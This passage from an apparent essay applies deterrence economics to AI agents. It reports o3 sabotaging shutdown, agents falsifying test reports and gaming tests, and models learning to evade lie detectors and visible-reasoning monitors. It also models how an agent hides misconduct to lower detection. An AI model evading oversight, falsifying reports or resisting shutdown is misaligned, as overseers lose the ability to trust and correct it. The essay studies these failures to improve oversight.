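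Gemini 3 Flash did almost exactly this when the prompt said that the regulation "requires" certified suppliers. It complied in every run with no fine mentioned, in 34% with the small fine, and in every run with the large one. When the prompt said only that a regulation existed, the small fine reduced compliance in half of the models. Kimi K2.5's compliance fell from 93% to 40%, and Grok 4.1 Fast's from 60% to 8%. When the wording was a command, other models, such as GPT-OSS-120B, complied in nearly all runs with or without the fine.

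The paper explains the drop as the daycare effect, in which a fine turns a prohibition into a price. Under Becker's model, an agent that reads "unlikely" and "$2,400" may instead have learned that the penalty is smaller than it had assumed, since a legal requirement implies some penalty even if nobody states it. Evidence of enforcement had the opposite effect. When Grok read that a peer company had been fined, its compliance at the small fine rose from 8% to 92%.

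The effect of wording is harder to explain as pure calculation. At the largest fine, Gemini complied in every run when given the command, but in only 18% of runs when told that certification was not mandatory and that other suppliers might cost extra, even though the stated audit and fine were the same. But the second wording also changes what the law requires, so the agent may have doubted that the fine would apply.

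Every combination raised both the likelihood of an audit and the size of the fine, so the experiment can't show which mattered. With at most 25 usable runs per condition, a single percentage can be off by about 10 points either way. The company would pay the fine, since the agent had no money of its own. An agent can correctly calculate its employer's expected costs without caring about any loss to itself.

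### Punishment that did not raise cooperation

In public-goods games, the players themselves bear the punishment. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had groups of four agents play ten rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round and could put any number of them into a shared pot, which returned 0.4 tokens to each player for every token contributed. An agent therefore lost 0.6 tokens for each one it put in, but the group as a whole gained.

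In one version, agents could then punish each other, paying 1 token to remove 3 from another player. This option raises people's final-round contributions by about 12 tokens. With the same option, final-round contributions fell by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens among six Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

The agents may still have taken punishment into account. In three of the six models, agents who contributed more received *more* punishment, so a rational player would have contributed less. The largest model did punish low contributors more, and each additional token contributed was associated with 0.25 less punishment. If that figure counts punishment points, contributing a token saved 0.75 tokens in punishment and cost 0.6, so contributing was profitable. The average final contribution still fell from 8.0 to 7.5 tokens.

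Teo cautions that the pattern of who punished whom was unstable, and that the software recorded unreadable punishment decisions as zero. The models are also small by current standards, and even in games without punishment they did not adjust their contributions over the rounds as people do. These games are better evidence that small models fail to learn from punishment within a conversation than that capable agents would ignore a penalty they understood.

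### What else an audit warning may convey

Most of these experiments put information about enforcement in the prompt, which makes the results hard to interpret because the model may not believe it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put false statements in the prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small language model. When the unmodified model went along with a statement, it almost always said where the statement came from instead of presenting it as its own knowledge.

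They then trained the model on documents about thousands of other false facts, with the relevant fact in the prompt each time. On simple questions about new facts, the share of answers that treated the fact as the model's own knowledge rose from 9% to 86%. The method worked less well for events after the model's original training data ended, because the model had no earlier knowledge of them and tended to attribute them to the prompt. A newly announced inspection policy would be such an event.

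Sutradhar and Roger don't claim that their model believes what it reads about its own situation, because behavior alone can't distinguish believing a statement from going along with it. The coding agent might act as though inspectors check half of all reports just because the prompt implies that the user wants it to.

A capable model may also recognize that it is in an experiment. Højmark and colleagues give examples in which a model read a stated grader preference as a trap and sided with the developer. In other examples, a model chose the users' preference because it expected graders to reward that, so it was seeking reward while appearing not to. An audit warning could similarly produce honest reports because the model infers that someone is testing its honesty, and the effect might vanish in ordinary use.

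Delay has received even less attention than severity. Ozer and Nti did measure how models say they weigh time, using a questionnaire with choices such as $54 today or $55 in 117 days. It assumes that an amount A after D days is worth

V = A / (1 + kD)

so a higher k means more impatience. The models' median k ranged from 0.0003 to 0.006. At the upper end, a loss of 30 units a month away would count as about 25 units. But adding pressure as a follow-up question in the same conversation raised k about 12.6-fold, which at the upper end would cut the same loss to about 9 units. Such unstable answers, about money the models would never receive, are a weak basis for predicting how an agent would respond to a late penalty.

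### Separating deterrence from a cue

A better experiment would keep audits out of the prompt and use finetuning to vary what the agent believes about them. Two copies of the coding agent could learn from matched documents that a falsified report carries a 30-unit penalty if an inspector finds it. Copy A would also learn that inspectors check 90% of reports on Python programs and 10% of reports on JavaScript programs. Copy B would learn the reverse rates. The documents would attribute the difference to staffing, so that the difference doesn't suggest that lying about one language is worse.

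Both copies then do the same tasks with the same prompts. If F is the rate of falsification, the effect of the inspection rate is

½[F_A(JavaScript) − F_A(Python)] + ½[F_B(Python) − F_B(JavaScript)]

Any general tendency to falsify more in one language cancels out. So does an increase in honesty from reading about audits, as long as it affects both languages equally. Recognizing the tasks as a test shouldn't produce a difference either, unless the agent also reasons about which reports the inspectors check.

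Further copies could separate the inspection rate from the penalty. With a gain of 10 units, the two explanations make different predictions:

| What the agent learns | Expected penalty | If it weighs expected penalties | If inspection is only a reminder to be honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% inspected, 30 deducted | 15 | Mostly honest | More honest than at 10% |
| 10% inspected, 150 deducted | 15 | Mostly honest | Same as the next row |
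| 10% inspected, 30 deducted | 3 | Mostly falsifies | Less honest than at 50% |
| 50% inspected for statistics, nothing deducted | 0 | Mostly falsifies | Same as the first row |
| 50% inspected, 30 deducted in the next episode | 15, but later | Honest only if it counts later reward | Same as the first row |

A deduction of 150 might itself signal that the developer takes falsification seriously. Testing more combinations with the same expected penalty would help, because there is no particular reason to expect a model responding to that signal to be equally honest in all of them.

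The experiment needs a model that sometimes falsifies reports even though it understands that it shouldn't. Claude Opus 5.5 would probably falsify too few, and models that cheat because their instructions are ambiguous would be responding to the ambiguity rather than to the expected penalty. A checkpoint from before safety training, like the late o3 one, would be more suitable. The experimenters would also have to confirm that the model recalls the implanted odds during the task, since Højmark and colleagues found that their models recalled implanted beliefs poorly in some environments.

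Each row requires its own finetuning. Sutradhar and Roger's single model, which takes new facts from its prompt, could eventually reduce the amount of finetuning needed, but in their first attempts to change a model's beliefs about being tested, it did not clearly outperform an ordinary prompt. The experimenters would also need almost 400 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between falsification rates of 40% and 50%.

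## Agents with too little to lose

So far, the developer could always make the penalty as large as deterrence required. But a judgment-proof offender has less to lose than that. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like a liability of $30,000. If y is the most an agent can lose, it refrains from misconduct only when

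p · min(s, y) ≥ b

Suppose the coding agent can lose at most 15 units. At p = 0.5, its expected penalty is at most 7.5, which is less than the gain of 10. The inspector would have to catch more than two thirds of the agent's false reports to deter it.

In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan propose distinguishing the problem of offenders who lack assets from that of offenders who escape detection, which economists used to treat as one. A larger penalty can make up for a low chance of detection, but not for a lack of assets.

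Having little to lose also makes an agent careless. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, writes the total cost to someone who might cause an accident as

x + p(x) · min(y, h)

where x is the cost of taking care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, and h is the harm. Suppose that careful checking takes the coding agent effort worth 4 units and lowers the chance of a harmful bug from 30% to 10%. If a bug does 40 units of harm, checking reduces the total of effort and expected harm from 12 to 8. But an agent with only 15 to lose faces a cost of 4.5 if it doesn't check and 5.5 if it does, so it doesn't check.

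A negligence rule works better here, because it penalizes an agent for a bug only if the agent failed to take proper care. The agent then loses 4 by checking and still loses 4.5 by not checking, so it checks. This works only if the developer can verify that the agent checked.

### Why an AI agent may have little at stake

The limit of 15 could come from the training setup. If the developer sets a floor of −5 on rewards, for instance to keep rare penalties from destabilizing training, getting caught falsifying can only lower the agent's reward from 10 to −5. A floor of 0 makes the problem worse, because an agent that can't fix the bug gets 0 whether it admits this or the inspector catches it lying. Lying then has the higher expected reward unless detection is certain. The coding agents that Ozer and Nti tested were in a similar position, since they couldn't pass every test without cheating.

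A deployed agent usually owns nothing that a court could take. If it keeps no memory between tasks, it also can't learn from past penalties, and a bad reputation won't deter it unless that reputation affects its current task. Deletion and withdrawal don't deter an on-episode reward-seeker either, because it seeks reward only within the current episode.

Even an agent that values staying in use may have little to lose. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider human-level AIs whose goals differ from their owners'. Such an AI already expects its owner to shut it down or retrain it, so the threat of further sanctions does little to deter it. Suppose the coding agent values staying in use at 100 units but thinks there is a 90% chance that the developer will soon replace it anyway. Withdrawing it as a penalty then takes away only 10 units on average. At p = 0.5, the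 expected penalty is 5 units, half the gain from a false report.

Copies raise a different problem, which *How to Count AIs* illustrates with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, punishing Anna alone deters neither. Anna might even confess to Betty's offenses and give Betty her assets so they can't be seized. The law would have to treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

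Some evidence suggests that models distinguish between losing one copy and losing the last one. *How to Count AIs* cites experiments in which Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, found that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. This is consistent with models caring about their copies, but the wording may also have suggested that resistance was expected. In the blackmail scenario described earlier, threats to other instances of the agent had no consistent effect.

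### Gambling near the end

Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, show mathematically how an agent with little left to lose comes to take risks that the person it works for would reject. Their agent has a budget B, which grows or shrinks with each reward. If the budget reaches zero, the agent has to stop. A loss greater than the budget costs the agent only what remains, so the reward it experiences is

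max(−B, R)

where R is the true reward. The value of an action is the average of this limited reward plus the value of whatever the agent can still earn afterwards. The limit on losses encourages gambling, while the prospect of future rewards encourages caution, because an agent that runs out of budget loses them all.

In one example, an AI assistant helps a person who will end the conversation if their accumulated satisfaction falls to zero. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extremely detailed one. The person has 10 units of satisfaction left, and one round remains.

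| Action | Possible results | True average | Average to the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% +10, 10% −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | 95% +10, 5% −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best for the person, but the assistant can lose only 10 of the 100 units, so it prefers the extreme one. Changing the −100 to −10,000 wouldn't affect its choice. Raising the reward for a satisfied user doesn't help either, since the extreme answer satisfies the user slightly more often. The only change to the outcome rewards that would alter its choice is raising the reward for asking for more detail from 1 to above 9.

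Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that an agent becomes risk-seeking if its budget is small enough and it is close enough to the end. It tends to be overcautious if its budget is small but the end is far off. It chooses the action with the highest average reward if its budget is large enough.

The same reasoning applies to the coding agent with 15 units left. Suppose the inspector takes all 15 units if the agent is caught filing a false report, and the developer then withdraws the agent. If the agent expects to earn V units from later tasks, it has 15 + V to lose. At p = 0.5, it reports honestly as long as V is at least 5. On its last task, V is zero, so it falsifies the report. An on-episode reward-seeker counts V only if the later tasks belong to the same episode.

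In a small test, language models started with $1 and chose between two coins. A silver coin paid $1 every time, while a gold coin won or lost $10 with equal probability, and the game ended if the money ran out. Over three rounds, a player who starts with gold and then plays optimally ends with $6.88 on average, compared with $6.50 for starting with silver. Three reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose gold when they could reason at length, but silver when told to reason briefly or when the game lasted ten rounds. Two models without extended reasoning always chose silver.

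The researchers present this as an illustration, not a statistical result. The prompt told the models to maximize their expected returns, so the test shows that they could find the gamble, not that they would take it in real work. Still, the test suggests that better reasoning could make this problem worse.

### Withholding the reward

In the baseline, the agent keeps the 10 units it gained from a false report even if the inspector catches it. The developer could instead withhold them until after an audit. Shavell notes that an offender's gain counts toward the offender's assets if it is still available to pay a judgment. An agent with 15 units of its own then has 25 to lose. To deter it, the inspector has to catch only 40% of false reports instead of 67%, so the agent is honest at p = 0.5.

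An agent with nothing of its own to lose only returns to where it started when it forfeits the gain, so it still falsifies unless detection is certain. Withholding the gain also doesn't help if the limit of 15 comes from a reward floor of −5, because the drop from 10 to −5 already includes losing the gain.

In that case, the developer could add a bond of 10 units to the reward for every report and take it away if an audit fails. An honest report would earn 10, an undetected false one 20, and a detected one −5. The agent would again have 25 to lose. These units cost the developer nothing in training. But lowering the floor to −15 would have the same effect on the differences between rewards, so a bond brings back whatever problem the floor was meant to prevent.

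A delayed audit also delays the reward for honest work, which gives a short-sighted agent less reason to do that work. Neither a bond nor a withheld reward makes the audit better at finding false reports.

### Giving agents property and rights

Salib and Goldstein propose a more ambitious solution, letting AIs hold property, make contracts and sue for damages, as companies already can. Their main aim is to prevent violent conflict between humans and AIs. If both sides can trade, each gains more from years of exchange than from destroying the other. An AI might, for example, provide a cure for a disease in return for computing power to use for its own goals. Property also gives the AI something a court can take away.

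Salib and Goldstein don't think a right not to be shut down would be enough. Humans couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AIs became more capable, and it would benefit AIs only by making humans worse off. Trade benefits both sides, so both have a reason to continue it. In their view, humans have to grant AIs the basic rights that trade requires before they can effectively impose legal duties on them.

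In the podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (AXRP, 2025), Salib discusses AIs that can't pay for the harm they have done. Bankruptcy usually limits what debtors can lose, because it lets them walk away from debts larger than their assets. The law doesn't have to offer this to AIs. A court could make an AI pay from future earnings, so a newly created AI with no money could still have a lot to lose. If the coding agent had 15 units and expected to earn 50 more, it could lose the full amount of a 30-unit penalty.

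This works only for an AI with good prospects. Salib acknowledges that some AIs may earn little because others are better. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that newer models could quickly make an AI obsolete. An AI that expects to become obsolete soon is in much the same position as the assistant in its last round.

Giving AIs rights could also take away the developer's most direct way of correcting them. If a capable AI doesn't want its goals changed, respecting its wishes would mean ending its training, including the penalties that work even on an agent that can't foresee them. When Filan raised this point in the interview, Salib replied that he had not thought about it very much. The proposal also wouldn't protect people from an AI so capable that humans have nothing it would trade for, or from one that values human suffering above everything else.

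Other proposals differ on how far such rights should go. *Against Coercion* (2026) would give AIs inalienable ownership of their weights and of the computing resources they need to exist. This might reassure an AI that fears deletion, but these assets would add nothing to deterrence because nobody could threaten to take them away. The more cautious *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) would probably deny personhood to systems that are essentially impossible to align, so that developers could legally install off-switches in them. It concedes that systems without this status may become more adversarial as a result, and these systems would also have the least to lose.

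### One legal identity for many copies

The threat of losing property deters an agent only if the agent that misbehaves is the one that loses it. For this purpose, *How to Count AIs* proposes the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", a new kind of company that humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Each action would need a digital signature, and the AI holding the main key could give other AIs limited permissions, such as spending up to $100. A court could then trace a false report to an A-corp without deciding whether the seventeen copies involved were one agent or seventeen.

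The argument for deterrence is that AIs need resources, above all computing power, to achieve their goals. If one copy commits an offense, the A-corp pays, and all the copies have fewer resources. The AI holding the main key therefore has a reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, and to monitor the rest. A-corps that choose badly should run out of money and disappear. In the example of the twins, a shared A-corp would prevent Anna from taking the blame while Betty kept the assets.

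This solves the problem of copies better than the problem of assets. The paper favors limited liability for owners, so they would normally lose only what they invested. An owner could therefore put very little money into an A-corp and have it take large risks. The proposed safeguards include the costs of registering and funding a new A-corp and the existing power of courts to hold owners personally liable for an underfunded company. Neither guarantees that an A-corp can pay for serious harm.

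The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued that businesses run by algorithms should be banned because they would be useful mainly for crime and could move to the places with the weakest rules. The paper replies that governments could require registration for access to US markets and computing power. Even with universal registration, the threat would have no effect on an agent that pursues only a high score on its current task. Such an agent might spend all of the A-corp's money to get it.

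### Satisfying cheap preferences

If an agent wants something the developer can easily provide, such as a high score, the developer could provide it by default and withhold it only for misconduct. This gives the agent something to lose and, unlike a larger penalty, also reduces what it gains by cheating. Suppose the coding agent receives 9.5 units for an honest report whether or not the tests pass, 10 for an undetected false report and 0 for a detected one. If the inspector catches a false report with probability p, the agent receives 10 · (1 − p) units on average for falsifying, so catching 5% of false reports is enough to remove the incentive. The developer doesn't need a reward below zero or any change in the law.

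The developer has to find out what the agent wants, and the agent may not reveal it if it expects the developer to disapprove. The agent also has to believe that the developer will deliver the promised reward. If the agent wants its behavior reinforced, the developer could calculate a weight update from that reward and apply it only to a copy that nobody uses. This is easy as long as the agent doesn't care which copy does the work. An agent that wants its own updated weights in use would be much harder to satisfy.

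Almost guaranteed rewards may also make an agent lazy. The coding agent gives up only half a unit by not fixing the bug, so the developer has to rely on a small bonus or on the agent's other motives for good work. Such rewards might even improve some models' work, because an agent that is mostly helpful but also wants a high score could stop looking for ways to game the tests.

The greater danger is an agent with ambitious goals as well as easily satisfied ones. Its desire for a high score may keep it working on its assigned tasks. Once the developer satisfies that desire, the agent's other motives have more influence on what it does. The threat of losing its reward still discourages misconduct that the developer might detect, but it won't deter an agent that is confident it can take control and prevent any future losses.

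### Making the developer pay

The usual legal answer to an offender with too little to lose is to hold someone else liable too. Employers can be liable for their employees, and parents for their children. According to Shavell, this reduces risk to the extent that the other party has assets at stake and can control the offender. A developer meets both conditions better than an AI agent does, although a sufficiently large accident could exceed even a developer's assets. Shavell gives the example of a power company with about $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in damage.

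Compulsory insurance is meant to close this gap. In Shavell's example, a person with $100,000 has a 1% chance of causing $1 million in harm. Without insurance, their expected liability is only $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of coverage, a fair premium is $5,000, so the person pays for much more of the expected harm in advance.

Insurance also makes people more careful if the insurer can see their precautions and adjust the premium accordingly. Reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points then saves the insured person $500, compared with $100 without insurance. If the insurer can't see the precautions, coverage weakens the incentive to take care, and full coverage removes it. For the coding agent, an insurer could check whether the developer runs the tests independently, but would find it harder to judge whether the training produced an honest model.

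Requiring a minimum level of assets avoids this problem but can exclude people who should take part. A chemical plant might be capable of causing millions of dollars in damage but cause only $100,000 on average. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would shut out firms that could easily pay for the average harm. For this reason, Shavell finds that the best asset requirement is always below the full potential harm.

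All of this deters the company and affects the agent only through changes the company makes in training or design. If the prospect of damages leads the developer to catch 70% of false reports instead of 50%, the agent with 15 to lose faces an expected penalty of 10.5 and reports honestly. The developer could also retrain the agent, or run the tests itself so the agent has no report to falsify.

*How to Count AIs* argues that human liability will still not be enough. The responsible person may be abroad, bankrupt or impossible to find, and nobody can monitor every decision an agent makes without losing the benefit of delegating the work. The paper compares relying on human liability to a legal system that could punish Walmart for an employee's murders but could not punish the employee. This comparison understates what a developer can do by retraining the agent. It fits better when the responsible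 person is a user, who usually can't change the model, or when no reasonable precaution would have prevented the harm.

There is no settled way to divide liability between an AI that owns property and its developer. In the AXRP interview, Salib opposes making the developer bear all of it, since the developer would no longer control an AI acting for itself. But he sees a case for holding the developer liable for negligent training, because that gives the developer a reason to make the AI safer before release. Filan suggests requiring each AI to buy insurance from its developer. Salib objects that the developer could then charge almost any price, while letting the AI buy insurance elsewhere would weaken the developer's incentive to make it safe.

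### Stopping an agent without deterring it

Incapacitation prevents misconduct by removing the ability to commit it. A developer can take away an agent's access to the test report, block a dangerous command before it runs or withdraw the agent from use. These measures work even on an agent that has nothing to lose or doesn't understand them.

Suppose the coding agent falsifies every report and the developer withdraws it at the first detection. At p = 0.5, the agent submits two false reports on average, including the one that the inspector catches. At p = 0.01, it submits 100. If the agent writes another 300 reports before the inspector discovers the false one, those 300 are false as well. Restricting access in advance avoids this delay but also prevents legitimate work that requires the same access.

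Incapacitation is in some ways easier with AI agents than with people, because a developer that controls the weights can withdraw every copy at once, but ending only one session leaves the others running. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that an AI can go offline temporarily without permanent harm, so safety measures may not conflict with its rights even if the law recognizes it as a person. But an agent that loses nothing from a temporary shutdown has no reason to avoid one, so the threat of it may be a poor deterrent.

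## Hiding misconduct instead of stopping it

Until now, the coding agent could either report honestly or falsify the report and accept a fixed chance of getting caught. Real offenders can also work to lower that chance. Economists call effort that makes detection less likely without improving compliance "avoidance". A company might shred documents, and the coding agent might work harder to make a false report look plausible.

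Becker's model leaves out offenders' efforts to avoid punishment. Malik (1990) added them in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* and found that the highest possible fine is then not necessarily the best one, because these efforts use up resources. In *Detection Avoidance*, the legal scholar Sanchirico (2006) generalized this into the principle that punishing an activity discourages it but also gives everyone who still engages in it a stronger reason to hide it.

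### The cheapest way to offend

Let a be the effort an agent puts into hiding, measured in units of reward, and let p(a) be the chance of detection at that level of effort. An agent that decides to offend chooses a to minimize

a + p(a) · s

where s is the penalty. The smallest total it can reach is the real cost of the offense, and the agent goes ahead if that cost is below the gain b.

For the coding agent, suppose that

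p(a) = 0.5 / (1 + a)

If the agent makes no effort to hide its false reports, the inspector catches half of them, as in the baseline. One unit of effort lowers this share to 25%, and three units lower it to 12.5%. For any penalty s above 2, the agent's best level of effort a satisfies 1 + a = √(s/2), which brings the sum of its effort and expected penalty to √(2s) − 1.

| Penalty | Effort spent on hiding | Chance of detection | Total cost of falsifying |
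|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.2 | 15.8% | 5.3 |
| 30 | 2.9 | 12.9% | 6.7 |
| 60 | 4.5 | 9.1% | 9.95 |
| 60.5 | 4.5 | 9.1% | 10 |

Hiding misconduct raises the penalty needed to offset a gain of 10 from 20 to 60.5. A penalty of 30 would be more than enough to deter an agent that couldn't hide its misconduct, but one that can hide it still makes a net gain of 3.3 units.

Doubling the penalty from 30 to 60 would deter falsification on tasks where the gain is between about 6.7 and 9.95. On the standard task, where the gain is 10, the agent falsifies as often as before but hides it better, so the inspector catches 91 of every 1,000 false reports instead of 129. A developer who counts only detected cases would conclude that misconduct had fallen by 29%. Langlais (2006), in *Detection avoidance and deterrence*, derives a more extreme result, in which tougher policies can lead to both fewer arrests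 and more crimes.

Raising the penalty deters less when the agent can hide, because each extra unit counts only in proportion to the current chance of detection, which hiding reduces. At a penalty of 30, one more unit raises the agent's total expected loss from falsifying, including the effort of hiding, by 0.13, compared with 0.5 if it couldn't hide. This increase shrinks further as the penalty grows. The penalty needed to deter a gain of b is now (b + 1)²/2, so it rises roughly with the square of the gain. A gain of 20 requires a penalty of 220.5 instead of 40. A gain of 10 requires 60.5, so an agent with only 50 units to lose is now judgment-proof, although 50 was more than enough to deter it before.

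### How a larger penalty can increase misconduct

In the example, a larger penalty never causes more false reports. But Nussim and Tabbach (2009), in *Deterrence and avoidance*, show that when offenders can hide their misconduct, either a larger penalty or more enforcement can increase offending.

This could happen, for example, if a method of hiding takes a lot of effort to set up but then covers every offense. Suppose the coding agent has ten reports to write, and falsifying would earn it 20 units on each of three reports and 6 units on each of the other seven. With 80 units of effort, it could make all its falsifications undetectable. Otherwise the inspector catches half.

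With a penalty of 20, the expected penalty is 10. The agent falsifies the three valuable reports without hiding and nets 30 units. Hiding would let it falsify all ten for a gain of 102, but the effort of hiding would take 80 of that and leave 22. If the developer raises the penalty to 30, falsifying the three reports without hiding nets only 15, so the agent hides and falsifies all ten. Raising the penalty further will not change this, because the inspector no longer catches anything.

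The offenses can become more serious as well as more numerous. Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) model cartels that respond to tougher punishment by spending more on secrecy, which lowers their chance of detection and affects how serious an offense they choose to commit.

### When severity still helps

A large penalty works much better against an agent that must give up a lot of reward to hide its misconduct. If each unit of hiding effort reduces the coding agent's reward by k units instead of 1, the penalty needed is (10 + k)²/(2k), for k up to 10.

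| Cost of a unit of hiding effort | Penalty needed | Chance of detection at that penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 50% |
| 5 | 22.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 36 | 17% |
| 1 | 60.5 | 9% |
| 0.1 | 510 | 1% |

If hiding costs 10 or more, it isn't worthwhile, and Becker's original figure of 20 applies again. Hiding misconduct is often burdensome for people. A successful liar has to anticipate every witness and document that an investigator might check, and Sanchirico thinks each hour an investigator spends probably requires at least an hour of the liar's time. Companies that avoid keeping records for fear of lawsuits also lose the use of those records.

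An AI agent may be closer to the bottom of the table, because it doesn't get tired and, unless training penalizes long answers, extra work on a cover story doesn't reduce its reward. But it still has to be able to construct a story that withstands scrutiny, and that may be the more important limit for current models.

The developer can also discourage hiding by punishing it directly. Suppose each unit of hiding effort brings a 10% chance of a separate 10-unit penalty. Each unit of effort then directly reduces the agent's reward by 2 on average, and the penalty needed to deter the false report falls from 60.5 to 36. However harshly the developer punishes hiding, the penalty needed for the false report can't fall below 20, because the agent can still falsify openly.

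Sanchirico's main objection is that his principle also applies to cover-ups. A penalty for destroying evidence gives people a reason to destroy evidence of the destruction. The bank Morgan Stanley stonewalled when a court ordered it to hand over emails, and again when the court ordered documents about the stonewalling. To discourage every layer, the law would have to punish each cover-up more than whatever it hides, without end. Courts can't tell the layers apart that well, and US sentencing guidelines tend to punish the later ones less.

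He therefore prefers to make hiding less effective. If employees secretly keep copies of incriminating documents to trade for lenient treatment, shredding the originals achieves little. But making hiding harder can also lead offenders to put more effort into it. If each unit of effort the coding agent puts into hiding becomes half as effective, the penalty needed to deter it again falls to 36. At a penalty of 30, however, the agent still falsifies, and it now puts 3.5 units of effort into hiding instead of 2.9.

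Tabbach and Nussim's *Controlling Avoidance* compares punishing avoidance afterwards with regulating it in advance, and finds that advance regulation, where feasible, reduces the incentive to hide misconduct. For the coding agent, this could be as simple as storing the test logs where the agent can't change them.

### What training on visible behavior teaches

An agent doesn't have to calculate any of this. Training makes any behavior that avoids deductions more likely, whether it is honest reporting or falsification that the inspector misses.

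Suppose the inspector catches 90% of false reports on one type of task and 10% on another, equally common type. The average is still 50%, and the penalty is 30. On average, an agent loses 5 units per false report if it falsifies both types equally, but gains 7 if it falsifies only the second. If the policy can tell the tasks apart, training pushes it toward falsifying only the second type, and the penalty would have to exceed 100 to prevent this.

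Some AI safety researchers expect that capable agents will usually learn to hide misconduct rather than stop it whenever their reward depends only on behavior that overseers can observe. A penalty for a detected lie could equally teach an agent not to lie or not to get caught lying. A high reward for an undetected lie is consistent only with the second lesson. Because overseers will always miss something, training reinforces avoiding detection consistently but honesty only some of the time.

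On this view, staging opportunities to cheat and penalizing agents that take them wouldn't solve the problem either, because an agent could learn to recognize the staged opportunities and still want to take real ones. Similarly, a driver fined by a hidden speed camera may conclude that this road has a camera and still enjoy speeding elsewhere.

Reinforcement learning regularly produces rules with exceptions when the exceptions increase reward. In Pac-Man, for example, a trained agent can learn to avoid the ghosts except when they turn blue. So training might not produce the rule "do not lie", even though it is simpler than a rule with exceptions.

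A better objection is that imperfect overseers are good enough if the agent can't find a pattern in what they miss. If the coding agent can't tell the two types of task apart, it faces a 50% chance of detection on every task, and any penalty above 20 favors honesty. Whether training teaches honesty or concealment then depends less on how many lies overseers miss than on whether the agent can predict which ones. The pessimists can reply that better models will also be better at predicting which lies overseers will miss.

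Their argument is mainly about future systems that get most of their abilities from reinforcement learning. Today's language models learn from a vast amount of human text before reinforcement learning begins, and developers can build on the norms of honesty in that text. But there are already some warning signs. When developers penalized a model for what its visible reasoning revealed, the reasoning changed to avoid triggering the monitor.

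### Selection for patience

Repeated corrections could also change which motives a model ends up with. A developer who sees a model cheat will usually train that behavior away and check again. Redwood Research argues that if training continues to reward cheating while the developer's checks penalize visible cheating, the combination favors models that balance the two. These models would pursue a longer-term goal, such as staying in use, and behave well when that serves the goal. Redwood credits Cotra with describing the broader pattern, in which training against observed misbehavior shifts the remaining misalignment toward longer-term goals.

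A drop in cheating after screening can mislead because the remaining cheats may be harder to catch. Suppose that of 100 candidate models, 60 are honest, 30 cheat openly and 10 cheat covertly. The developer's tests catch 90% of the open cheats and 10% of the covert ones, and the developer discards every model that fails. About 60 honest models, 3 open cheats and 9 covert ones remain. The share of cheats has dropped from 40% to 17%, which is a real gain. But three quarters of the remaining cheats are covert, up from one quarter, so the next round of the same tests will catch a much smaller share of them.

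Screening would do more harm if training also eliminated the honest models because they score worse than the ones that cheat. Redwood Research worries about this case, which becomes more likely as developers train on real usage, where they notice sloppy or deceptive work and penalize exactly what they noticed. Redwood presents this as speculation about future systems. It adds that visible misbehavior can be useful because it might persuade a developer to slow down or pay for more careful training instead of just suppressing the behavior.

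### Evidence that penalties can produce real honesty

An agent penalized for the lies its overseers catch may become honest in general, or it may only learn to tell lies they don't catch. Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested this in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* and found both outcomes.

The researchers built a dataset of about 65,000 situations, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one, an app's internal log records that it recommended age-inappropriate content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it. A lie detector that reads a language model's internal signals checked the answers. Simulated human raters valued an undetected lie at 2, the truth at 1 and a detected lie at −1.

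With these numbers, a lie earns an average reward of 2 − 3p, where p is the chance of detection, so honesty earns more reward if the detector catches more than a third of lies. The detector caught between about 35% and 99.8% of lies, depending on how many false alarms Cundy and Gleave allowed. If the model couldn't affect which lies were caught, honesty should have earned more reward at nearly every setting. Yet some models trained with GRPO, the algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task, ended up lying more than 85% of the time and evading the detector.

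Other models became honest, even though undetected lying would still have earned them more. Three conditions helped:

- The detector caught a high enough share of lies.
- A strong penalty kept the model close to its starting point.
- The model had little opportunity to explore. With direct preference optimization, which trains on a fixed set of answers instead of the model's own attempts, deception stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.

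Training can't reward an evasive lie that the model never tries, just as it can't penalize misconduct that never occurs. Limited exploration can therefore keep a model from learning to tell such lies. This protection may not last, since developers mostly want their models to explore, and more capable models will find more of them.

The experiment is better evidence that training can preserve honesty than that penalties can create it. Meta had already trained the models to be honest chat assistants, and keeping them close to that starting point helped. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the lies were simple contradictions of information in the prompt. Still, the results count against the view that training with an imperfect detector always leads to concealment.

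### Lower penalties for offenders who confess

A developer can make confessing more attractive to the agent than hiding, for example with Polinsky and Shavell's reduced penalty for confessions. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, show that reducing the penalty this way also lowers enforcement costs. If the penalty for confessing equals the expected penalty for not confessing, the same people offend as before, but the authority no longer has to investigate those who confess.

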